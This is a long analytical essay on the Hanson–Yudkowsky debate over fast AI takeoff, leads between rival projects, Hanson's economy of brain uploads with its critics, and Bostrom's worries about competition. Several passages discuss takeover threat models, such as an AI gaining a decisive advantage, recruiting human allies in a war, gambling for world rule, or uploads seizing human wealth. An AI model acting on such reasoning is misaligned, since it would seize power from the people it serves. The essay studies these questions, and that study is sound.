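*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the jump to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But he told Hanson that a rise lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

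### Hanson's reply

Hanson concluded from Engelbart's example that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A brilliant team can have the right idea decades early and still not get far ahead. He made a similar point about the value of trade to futurists, who he thought tend to imagine self-sufficient factories, colonies and research groups. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead.

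Hanson also argued from history. Humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, which could not copy what humans were doing. The gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily between people. He therefore expected the next big jump to be worldwide, unless the barriers to copying AI were more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those between farmers and hunters.

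Hanson also expected AI designs to converge. New technologies often start in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, and competitors can then copy one another's improvements. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many smaller parts and pieces of knowledge inside it. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, the whole industry may grow very quickly without one project pulling far ahead.

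An AI that depended on architecture would need a long run of deep insights. Hanson imagined twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness, for a total gain of about a million times, or six orders of magnitude. He thought this "nowhere near enough", because he guessed that an AI would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Yudkowsky, who also disagreed with Hanson about how fast an AI could improve, thought that a rise of two to six orders of magnitude past a critical point would be enough for the AI to develop nanotechnology, with more growth to follow. Hanson's twenty insights would reach the top of that range.

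Hanson conceded that one group could win, gaining enormous wealth, if it made the last breakthrough in uploading when computers were already far cheaper than human workers. But he also worried about the effects of predicting such a win, because people who believe a rival intends to take everything have reason to stop cooperating and fight. He therefore thought most people would see an announced plan to build a world-dominating AI as an act of war, however kind its intended values.

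AI has since developed in ways that fit parts of both views. Large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's remark that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Most of them also use variants of one published design, the transformer, so the architectures did converge. Yet a single model can write programs, discuss law and answer questions in biology. Yudkowsky had expected that an AI able to do a job like biological research could learn many other jobs, and had doubted that AI would consist of many narrow specialists. He later acknowledged that AI had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied.

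### Lags between rivals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked for historical evidence of how far ahead a leading project usually is. For most of history, the gaps were enormous. China, for example, kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. He then listed six races between the United States and the Soviet Union for technologies that mattered to their military strength or prestige.

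| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

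The lag between the American and Soviet fusion bombs depends on what counts as a fusion bomb. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet bomb to 1953, a year after the American one, but the figure of 36 months fits the Soviet test of a more advanced design in 1955.

From lags of this size, he concluded that if a takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) lasted only days, two projects would almost never go through it at the same time. If it took decades, several projects probably would. If it took months or a few years, either outcome was possible.

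One project may gain a large lead over another even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagined a year-long takeoff in which a project needs nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before another, it finishes three months before the second reaches the crossover. He compared them to two cyclists on a hill, with the gap widening as the one in front goes over the top.

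In this scenario, any lead longer than three months has the same result, and five of the six historical lags were longer than that. The numbers are illustrative, though, and the scenario assumes that the second project gets no faster by watching the first. On the reading-group page for this chapter, KatjaGrace objected that in the months before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar rate.

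Bostrom thought the mathematical ideas behind public-key cryptography might be a closer parallel to AI than rockets were, because inventing them required no new factories. Academics published the main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret. Competitors can therefore be years behind on an idea without knowing that anyone is ahead.

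A lead in technology also has to become power over other people. On the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a $1 billion budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became a thousand times as productive. Even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest share of world output, and he thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it take theirs. He accepted that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone.

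Other commenters thought Christiano's standard was too demanding, since a project could target armies or steal resources without outproducing the world. One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large empires with a few hundred men each. Others replied that much of their success was due to European diseases and local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

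The holder of a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. Bostrom recalled that in the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others proposed threatening the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike, while some wanted a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States did neither. A commenter suggested that no American government would have accepted a 50% chance of being destroyed for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might.

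### What the nuclear dates show

The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong considered these gaps substantial, particularly because the two fastest followers had both drawn on the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union through spies and Britain as a formal participant. With gaps like these, they argued, a country that started an intelligence explosion first could secure a monopoly much more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear one.

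The same dates fit Hanson's view fairly well. The Manhattan Project's methods leaked even though it was a secret wartime military programme. The Soviet Union followed four years later with the help of espionage. It might have taken longer entirely alone, but serious competitors rarely work that way. France and China needed 15 and 19 years, partly because they had to build plants for uranium or plutonium. A follower could copy an AI program in moments, though it would still need enough computers to run it.

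The dates also leave out the feedback in an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps design better AI. An atomic bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb. Faster growth makes a lead of the same length matter more. In an economy that doubles every sixteen years, a four-year lead makes the leader only about 19 percent bigger. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson guessed that a future economy might double every week to every month. If it doubled every month, a four-month lead would make the leader 16 times bigger. If it doubled every week, even the one-month lag in human spaceflight would make the leader about 20 times bigger.

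Hanson's own growth rates would produce a dominant leader if the growth took place inside one project. He was right to call locality "the real sticking point". Shulman and Armstrong described the same question as a balance between growth inside a project and the spread of technology between projects.

### When a lead grows

A small formula makes the balance easier to see. Let G be the gap between the leader and the follower, counted in doublings of capability. Suppose that better AI helps the leader with its research, so that the gap widens each month by a fraction a of its current size. Copying, leaks, trade and departing staff close a fraction d of it. Then

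monthly change in G = (a − d) × G

If *a* is 10 percent and *d* is 15 percent, the gap halves about every 14 months. If the leader becomes more secretive and *d* falls to 5 percent, the gap doubles about every 14 months. The formula treats both rates as fixed, and the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is largely about whether they would stay fixed. Yudkowsky expects *a* to jump when an AI can do its own research, so even a long period in which rivals kept up would be little evidence that they would continue to.

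In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, also published by the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more. He later added a note saying that the original argument had "made a big mistake", so the figure should carry little weight.

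RAND has since proposed the idea of a decisive economic advantage, in which a leader uses its AI throughout the economy and reinvests the gains. If those gains widen the gap faster than followers can close it, the early lead becomes lasting dominance. This path doesn't require a secret project or a takeover in a week, but the leader has to sell or use its AI widely, which gives competitors more chances to study it.

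Another recent piece, Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, returns to the comparison with nuclear weapons, predicting that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage perhaps comparable only with theirs. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that whoever is about to come second has a strong incentive to stop the leader first. If the United States were three months from superintelligence and China six, China might consider attacking American data centres. A follower can therefore reduce a lead by force as well as by copying, but the formula doesn't include force.

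### What to look for in current leads

Public rankings of AI models are the most visible evidence of how close the companies are, and the easiest to misread. If first place changes often, the companies' released models must be close. But the order also depends on who released a model most recently, and the rankings leave out models that companies use only internally. A leader that withholds its best system could be pulling away while the rankings show a near tie, much as British cryptographers were ahead without anyone outside knowing. It is more useful to compare each company's best internal models on the same date.

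Chinese models, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. A follower six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubles once a year, but only a quarter if it doubles every three months.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is direct evidence against one of Yudkowsky's barriers. He expected AIs with different designs to have great difficulty exchanging what they had learned. Distillation needs only the stronger model's answers, so the two models do not have to store knowledge in the same way. But a company can cut off access to those answers by keeping the model to itself. Hanson's view would gain support if followers continued to keep pace with models they cannot query.

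Chip export controls test a different part of his argument. If restricted developers know the leading methods but fall steadily further behind, computing power is limiting them and access to ideas is not enough. If they keep up by using their chips more efficiently, ideas matter more. Even the leading AI companies still depend on outside firms for hardware and electricity, so none of them has the self-sufficiency that made Yudkowsky's upload team so dangerous.

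A large measured speed-up in one AI research task can mean a modest one overall. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster but does not speed up the rest, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Yudkowsky made much the same point about automation in 2008, when he argued that a process cannot run at full speed while people still have to do some of the steps. And if every developer can buy the same AI research assistant, they all speed up and nobody gains a lead.

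The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be a developer's lead, measured in doublings, that keeps growing after its own AI takes over most of its research, even though rivals know roughly what it is doing. Hanson's view would look much stronger if several developers reached that point months apart and the later ones still caught up.

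## The case for a competitive economy of uploads

If no project gets far enough ahead to rule the others, the world after advanced AI will contain many competing minds. In his 1994 article and again in *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson used standard economics to work out how such a world might function if its workers were software. He concluded that wages would collapse, total wealth would grow extraordinarily fast, and ordinary humans would live off their investments.

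### Copying before understanding

Hanson started from the idea that AI might be one of the hardest design problems people ever face. He based this on his nine years in AI research, and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone knew how to design an AI to run on them. Uploading doesn't require that knowledge, so it could succeed first.

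He expected a sharp transition on the day uploads became good enough for paid work, because investors could then make money by funding them. The first uploads wouldn't need convincing bodies, since they could write novels or do mathematics with crude eyes and fingers.

### From one lawyer to a whole trade

In Hanson's example, an uploaded contract lawyer has to decide whether to allow a copy of herself. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and someone else offers to pay for the copy. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus any savings it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are high enough, the copy can start in debt, with a loan to buy its own hardware.

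The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and each new lawyer pushes the wage down a little. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest income that any capable upload will accept. Most uploads might refuse to work for that wage, but the willing ones can still supply as many lawyers as clients want. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though the number of lawyers has risen, and copies of a few people may fill the whole trade.

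Other trades would follow more slowly. Hanson noted that people learn most of a job by working alongside others, and that early uploads would be bad at physical work, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Identical copies might also lack the variety of ideas that creative work needs.

He told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would have three parts: the cost of running its hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. A passage from the book, quoted on the economics site Econlib, adds the condition that uploads have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The passage also implies that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do the job, and copying would remove that scarcity.

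### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose clients spend $1 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, so the demand curve is

wage × number of lawyers = $1 billion

At first, 10,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and they will leave the profession if pay falls below $30,000. The hardware to run an upload costs $2,000 a year. Three lawyers become uploads. Ann won't let a copy of herself live on less than $12,000 a year, including hardware, while Ben and Carla will each accept $2,000, just enough to cover the hardware.

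| Annual wage | Lawyers at work | What happens at this wage |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | A first copy would earn 50 times its hardware cost |
| $30,000 | 33,333 | The last human lawyers leave |
| $12,000 | 83,333 | Ann stops making copies |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | Ben and Carla stop making copies |

In the end, 500,000 copies of Ben and Carla do all the work, and clients get 50 times as much work for the same money. Training costs barely matter. If they total $50 million a year for the whole trade, 475,000 copies work for about $2,105 each.

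Wages fall all the way to the hardware cost only if Ben has rivals at the bottom of the market, such as Carla, or if his copies undercut one another. If Ben were the only one willing to work for less than $12,000, and his copies acted together, they could charge just under $12,000, take the whole trade and each keep nearly $10,000 above the cost of their hardware. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise their decisions about copying to control prices.

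The hardware cost determines what each copy earns, and the demand curve determines how many copies there are. If halving the wage made clients want four times as many lawyers, 25 million copies would each earn $2,000, for a total income of $50 billion. A reader on Econlib asked what all these workers would produce, and why. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for uploads means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

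### Fast growth and human investors

Hanson expected wages to fall and growth to speed up for the same reason. Today, a business that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. In Angle Journal (2015), he argued that uploads would remove this limit, because their numbers could grow as fast as factories made computers.

He based his estimate of the speed on history. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and the economy about every 900 years under farming. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. The two transitions raised the growth rate by factors of about 250 and 60, and he thought another similar jump would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. His factors give about three weeks to three months, which still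 includes the one month he used in *The Age of Em*. Two transitions are little evidence for a pattern, and in the book he called this method "only a weak clue".

Humans would own nearly everything at first, including the land and the companies that make the hardware. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 in investments that kept pace would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no investments would have no wage to fall back on. In 1994, Hanson advised people to save more, spread their investments and look for ways to exchange part of their future wages for other assets.

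### Why he opposed delay and segregation

Hanson expected many voters to want a ban on uploads or on copying. Like Vinge, he thought that some country would go ahead anyway unless there was a world government or a strong international agreement. He also thought delay would make things worse, because computers would keep improving and the first uploads would then be able to run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a chance. The transition would also be more sudden, with a greater risk of military and social instability.

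This argument is about inequality among uploads. A delay could still reduce inequality among humans if governments used the time to spread ownership of capital.

If politicians had to do something, Hanson wanted them to tax uploads and copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. He acknowledged in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also admitted that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone.

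He thought it dangerous to keep uploads apart from everyone else. He pointed out that short people don't plot to kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live separately, and slaves have rebelled against their owners. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work, lend and trade within the same institutions as humans, and thought it especially unwise to treat them as property.

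In the book, Hanson presented this as a forecast of what would probably happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He also had reasons not to regard it as a catastrophe. Uploads could be poor without being hungry or ill, and those who made many copies would be choosing many poorer lives over one richer life, much as parents accept the expense of children. The uploads who copied themselves most would be those who least minded a hard life. This kind of selection worried other writers more than it worried him.

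### Hughes and the question of who is poor

The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book. Two years later he and Hanson argued about it by email, in an exchange published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes thought the forecast was really advocacy because it included so little about minimum wages, unions or democratic decisions. Hanson replied that economists usually start with light regulation because it is the simplest case to analyse, and that he had not rejected every policy he failed to mention.

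Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him who the poor would be. A single copy of an upload may have almost nothing while belonging to an enormous and successful family of copies. A human may have a much higher income but need far more to stay alive. Hanson suggested that the poorest would be the uploads that a high minimum wage prevented from existing.

Hughes answered that only existing people have rights, so limits on copying would make perfect sense. Hanson thought it good to create lives worth living, and he was not troubled by the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one. No forecast about wages can settle this disagreement, because someone who sides with Hughes can accept all of Hanson's economics and still want to prevent the result.

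They also disagreed about whether anyone could prevent it. Hanson imagined an upload named John Smith whose business needs 10,000 workers. An upload's hardware costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100 a year, so legal workers would cost Smith $1 million a year. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an upload efficiently. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages to more than ten times the unregulated level.

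Hughes replied that employers break labour laws everywhere, and that the solution is better enforcement, which technology should make cheaper. Both men accepted that wage rules would require global governance, because otherwise employers could move to places without them. The low wages therefore depend on both cheap copying and the lack of a world authority. A singleton could keep wages up by limiting the number of copies.

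### Caplan on slavery, growth and safety

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague, agreed that cheap copying would drive wages down. But in a critique on Econlib, he asked why employers would copy people with rich personal lives when they could copy humble workaholics who never complained.

Caplan thought such uploads would probably be slaves. In a later post on Econlib (2016), he explained that humans would at first choose which brains to copy and control the circumstances in which the copies woke up. An owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see how much they achieved, and use the results against all the others. Caplan thought harsh threats usually fail because free workers can quit and slave owners don't know how much each slave can do, but owners of uploads would face neither problem. As an example of threats working, he cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built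 a bomb quickly while fearing execution.

In answers included in Caplan's rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had never claimed that uploads would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argued that most people in history were not slaves, and that research on motivation suggests threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will. This is only partly reassuring, because volunteers could be wrong to expect good treatment.

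Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged 80 percent of the claims he picked to be wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson put the figure at 63 percent and attributed half of those disagreements to Caplan's belief that uploads would be like robots. The exercise mostly measures how much of the book's social detail depends on who gets copied. The predicted fall in wages doesn't depend on who gets copied, since an enslaved upload and a free one on a subsistence wage both cost about as much as their hardware. But slavery would undermine Hanson's claim that the copies' lives would be worth living.

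Caplan also called the forecast of monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". Even if uploads arrived, he gave it a chance of one in a million at most, because zoning rules, scarce resources and slow humans would get in the way. Hanson answered that farming and industry must have faced obstacles too, and people overcame them. Caplan said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the current growth rate, which would mean a doubling time of about seven and a half years. That is 90 times as long as Hanson's month, so both would be badly wrong if, for example, the economy doubled every year.

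Human safety was another weak point. Hanson hoped that uploads would leave human property alone, much as workers today don't rob retirees, because uploads and humans would rely on the same laws and financial system. Caplan replied that uploads would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in one human year would be about 40 percent.

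Caplan's figure requires about a hundred generations a year. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than humans and a generation took 25 years, there would be 40 generations a year, and the chance would be about 18 percent, which is still alarming.

Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. After a public debate in October 2016, Caplan wrote that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year. In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had meant at most 30 percent. His forecast was less comforting than his description of wealthy human retirees suggests.

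### Alexander on what the workers would become

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked the book, and in his *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex he described some of its strangest arrangements. In one, a company gives an upload a holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but at any moment 99.9 percent of the company's uploads are at work.

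Alexander expected employers to go further. They could give uploads the software equivalent of stimulant drugs, without the physical side effects, or control the parts of the mind that produce feelings of reward. The uploads might then never want to think about anything except their task. He saw little difference between this and an economy with no people in it.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such workers would not be the most productive. Breaks improve people's work even when they are already motivated, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and workers who build good relationships often do better than those who only complete tasks. This is a good argument about early uploads, whose minds nobody would know how to redesign. It is much weaker once engineers can keep only the useful effects of breaks and friendships, and Hanson said he was offering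 no long-term assurances.

Alexander also doubted that uploads would come first. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had advanced in twenty years, and they had typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level, while Hanson thought uploads might take only one. Alexander objected that larger surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and that Hanson had apparently not asked any neuroscientists about uploads. He added that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological equivalent, as when the Wright brothers built an aeroplane that did not flap its wings.

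### Language models came first

Alexander was right that AI would come before uploads. By 2026, AI systems built on large language models were writing software and doing other skilled work, while nobody had uploaded even a mouse. Hanson was partly right too, because developers did not have to understand intelligence well enough to program it by hand. They trained networks on human writing, and the networks learned to imitate much of what people produce without copying their brains.

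*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style, but it will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention. A true emulation would recall the memory or report having no such memory.

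By 2025, researchers had several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for a roundworm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that mammalian neurons are especially laborious to check. No method could yet record every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and researchers could not reliably work out what a neuron does from its connections. Fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

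In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself, controlled by a model with 139,255 neurons. But the fly cannot form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains. This is a serious gap for Hanson's purposes, since his uploads have to learn a trade. A map of a male fly's nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons, followed in September. Pinheiro (2026), in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, describes programmers connecting versions of the fly's brain to video games and trading bots, and says this is not mind uploading.

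A Stanford University team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners cannot pick out individual neurons, so despite the "digital twin" name, the result would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense. None of this refutes Hanson's guess that uploads would take about a century, but it leaves uploads far behind AI.

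### Which steps apply to AI agents

Much of Hanson's economic argument is about intelligent machines in general, so parts of it apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he pictured all jobs as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. While the water covers only low ground, people on the remaining land may earn more, because cheap machine work makes the work they still do more valuable. If the sea reaches a wide plateau, machines take over many jobs at once. If it covers everything, most people could no longer live on their wages.

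In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson found the same sequence in a formal model, with wages rising at first and possibly falling later. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence against his forecast.

Of the arguments about uploads, the one about cheap copying applies most directly to AI agents. A company that has trained one agent can run as many copies as its computers allow, spreading the cost of training across all of them. Where an agent does a job as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay the person much more than the agent costs to run. Hanson's advice to own a range of assets also applies, and in a 1994 footnote he recommended the same strategy in case AI arrived before uploads. He has also kept his growth forecast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expected the economy to eventually double every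 few months or faster.

The step about consent does not apply to these agents, because a company can start another one without asking whether the copy would find its life worth living. The company therefore doesn't need to find minds willing to accept low pay. An agent's earnings go to its owner, and fall to the cost of the hardware only if several owners compete. A company with the only capable agent would be in Ben's position without Carla, and could keep most of the gain. How far one developer leads the others therefore affects who gets rich as well as who might rule.

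Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that he expected only a modest practical difference between uploads and other AI, because employers would copy the most robot-like people anyway. The difference may be larger for human safety. Hanson hoped that uploads would respect human property partly because they would have social ties to humans and savings of their own to protect, but an AI agent might have neither.

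## The case that unchecked competition would destroy what people value

Hanson's upload economy is poor but full of people, and he thought most of them could find their lives worth living. Bostrom had already doubted that competition would stop there. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a world that keeps getting richer and more complex while everything people care about disappears from it. This could happen without any AI malfunctioning or anyone wanting it.

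He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution and technology have led somewhere good so far and will therefore continue to. Past progress may have been luck. Even if life failed on almost every planet where it began, everyone able to ask the question would be living on one of the exceptions. And even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it may end.

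### Outsourced minds and endless work

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that has to do its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module and give up its own ability to do arithmetic. It may later rent a language module, and finally an "executive-module" to read its goals and manage its affairs. Modules built to a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking lose their place in the economy.

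In Bostrom's scenario, systems of modules end up doing all the work, and possibly none of them is conscious. He compared them to corporations, which are complex and sometimes very capable, but which most people don't believe can feel pain. A civilisation made up only of unconscious systems could be immensely wealthy with nobody there to benefit. Bostrom thought a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one in a brain, so he was not objecting to machines replacing biological humans.

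He considered that modules might work well only when tailored to one another, in which case the most efficient package could be roughly a human mind. But human minds developed under the limits of neurons, which cannot be copied in parts or send large amounts of data from one head to another. He saw no reason to be confident that the same design would win without those limits.

In the other scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, sport and music were useful to our ancestors, or at least accompanied traits that were, but they may not help an upload compete for computer time.

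Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrated the process with an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so shorter strands copied faster and took over. By Sotala's account, only 220 of the original 4,500 bases were left after 74 generations. The comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because the RNA only had to copy itself, while an upload has to do something that somebody will pay for. One of Sotala's readers also noted that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction.

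### Why pleasures might stop paying

Bostrom thought humans were in an "evolutionary disequilibrium" because their desires evolved in a different environment and no longer maximise reproduction. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, but hardly anyone does. Given long enough, selection should favour people or cultures that want children for their own sake. One example is the Hutterites, a Christian community opposed to all birth control, who averaged nine children per woman.

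Pregnancy and childhood slow human population growth, but uploads would have neither. Once copying had pushed their income down to subsistence, as Hanson forecast, they would have little to spend on anything that did not pay for itself.

Art and play might survive as display. A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can grow one, and a poem or a party may similarly advertise the qualities of its author or host. Bostrom doubted that this would preserve much of what people value. Uploads would reproduce without courtship, and an auditor able to inspect a mind directly could certify its qualities more efficiently than a performance would demonstrate them. The surviving displays might also be worthless in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth.

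On *Superintelligence 17*, another page from Grace's reading group, someone asked why men don't already court women with an accountant's certificate of their wealth, fitness and social skills. One answer was that the first man to try it would look weird. So people can keep showing off even when a more efficient substitute exists, at least while their audience has ordinary human tastes, but Bostrom worried that selection would change the audience too.

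### Losing a share and losing everything

Bostrom distinguished two ways in which people who keep their pleasures might be outcompeted. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

A simple calculation shows how fast the share could shrink. Suppose one group reinvests all its returns and doubles its wealth every *D* years. Another group, the hobbyists, spends a fraction *c* of its returns on things it enjoys. After *t* years, the ratio of the hobbyists' wealth to the investors' wealth has changed by a factor of

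2^(−ct/D)

If *c* is 10 percent and wealth doubles every 15 years, the ratio halves every 150 years. Hobbyists who started with 99 percent of all wealth would still own half of it a thousand years later. If wealth doubles every month, as Hanson expected in an upload economy, the ratio halves every ten months. The hobbyists would then own half after five and a half years and 1 percent after eleven.

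The shrinking minority would still get richer in absolute terms throughout. Bostrom counted this as a disaster anyway, because the investors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He also doubted that the minority could protect its property from much more powerful neighbours. Someone who trusted the courts to protect that property, and who cared that good lives continued but not how many there were, would have much less to fear.

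The calculation assumes that pleasure always makes people less competitive. If breaks and friendships make people work better, as Hanson told Alexander, then *c* is zero or negative for those pleasures and selection will preserve them. Nobody knows how many of the things people value have this effect.

### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

One way to stop the process would be to prevent ruthless competitors from appearing. Error-checking could make copies exact, but new kinds of mind would still emerge from learning, upgrades and new combinations of modules. Preventing these changes too would require a static society, which Bostrom thought undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread.

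He preferred to change the financial incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human qualities, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most useful. In the calculation above, a 10 percent tax on the investors' returns would eliminate their advantage.

Bostrom argued that people might need a subsidy even for things they already enjoy, because property rights might fail, through theft or lobbying for unfair laws, and because people's values might drift over time. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future, but each can see that one contribution makes no difference, so they spend their money on something else.

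If one country adopts the tax and its neighbour doesn't, the calculation applies to the two countries, and the one with the tax loses ground every year. It may repeal the tax long before its rival overtakes it, because it can foresee that outcome. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, since it has no external competitors.

He didn't claim that either scenario was the default. He also left open whether anyone should promote a singleton now, since it might be a bad one. Sotala agreed that the danger was real but expected all such efforts to fail.

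Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* listed a singleton as one of three things that could stop competition from deciding the future. Separate powers might also coordinate closely without a world government, as countries did to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that a region could ignore its rivals and keep its way of life, though it would still lose its share of the world's wealth.

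### Burning the cosmic commons

Taxes and courts depend on somebody owning the thing in dispute. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what happens when nobody does. He imagined colonists spreading from star to star, with each colony building up resources and then launching "seeds", craft that can found new colonies. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

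Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony at the frontier then has *N*/*A* successors. Suppose that figure is 2. Some colonists could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still leave more than one successor each. Their descendants would pull ahead while continuing to multiply, and the colonists they passed would no longer be at the frontier. This goes on until

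N/A = 1

At the frontier, then, colonies turn all their growth into speed. A colony might launch a trillion seeds and have one of them arrive.

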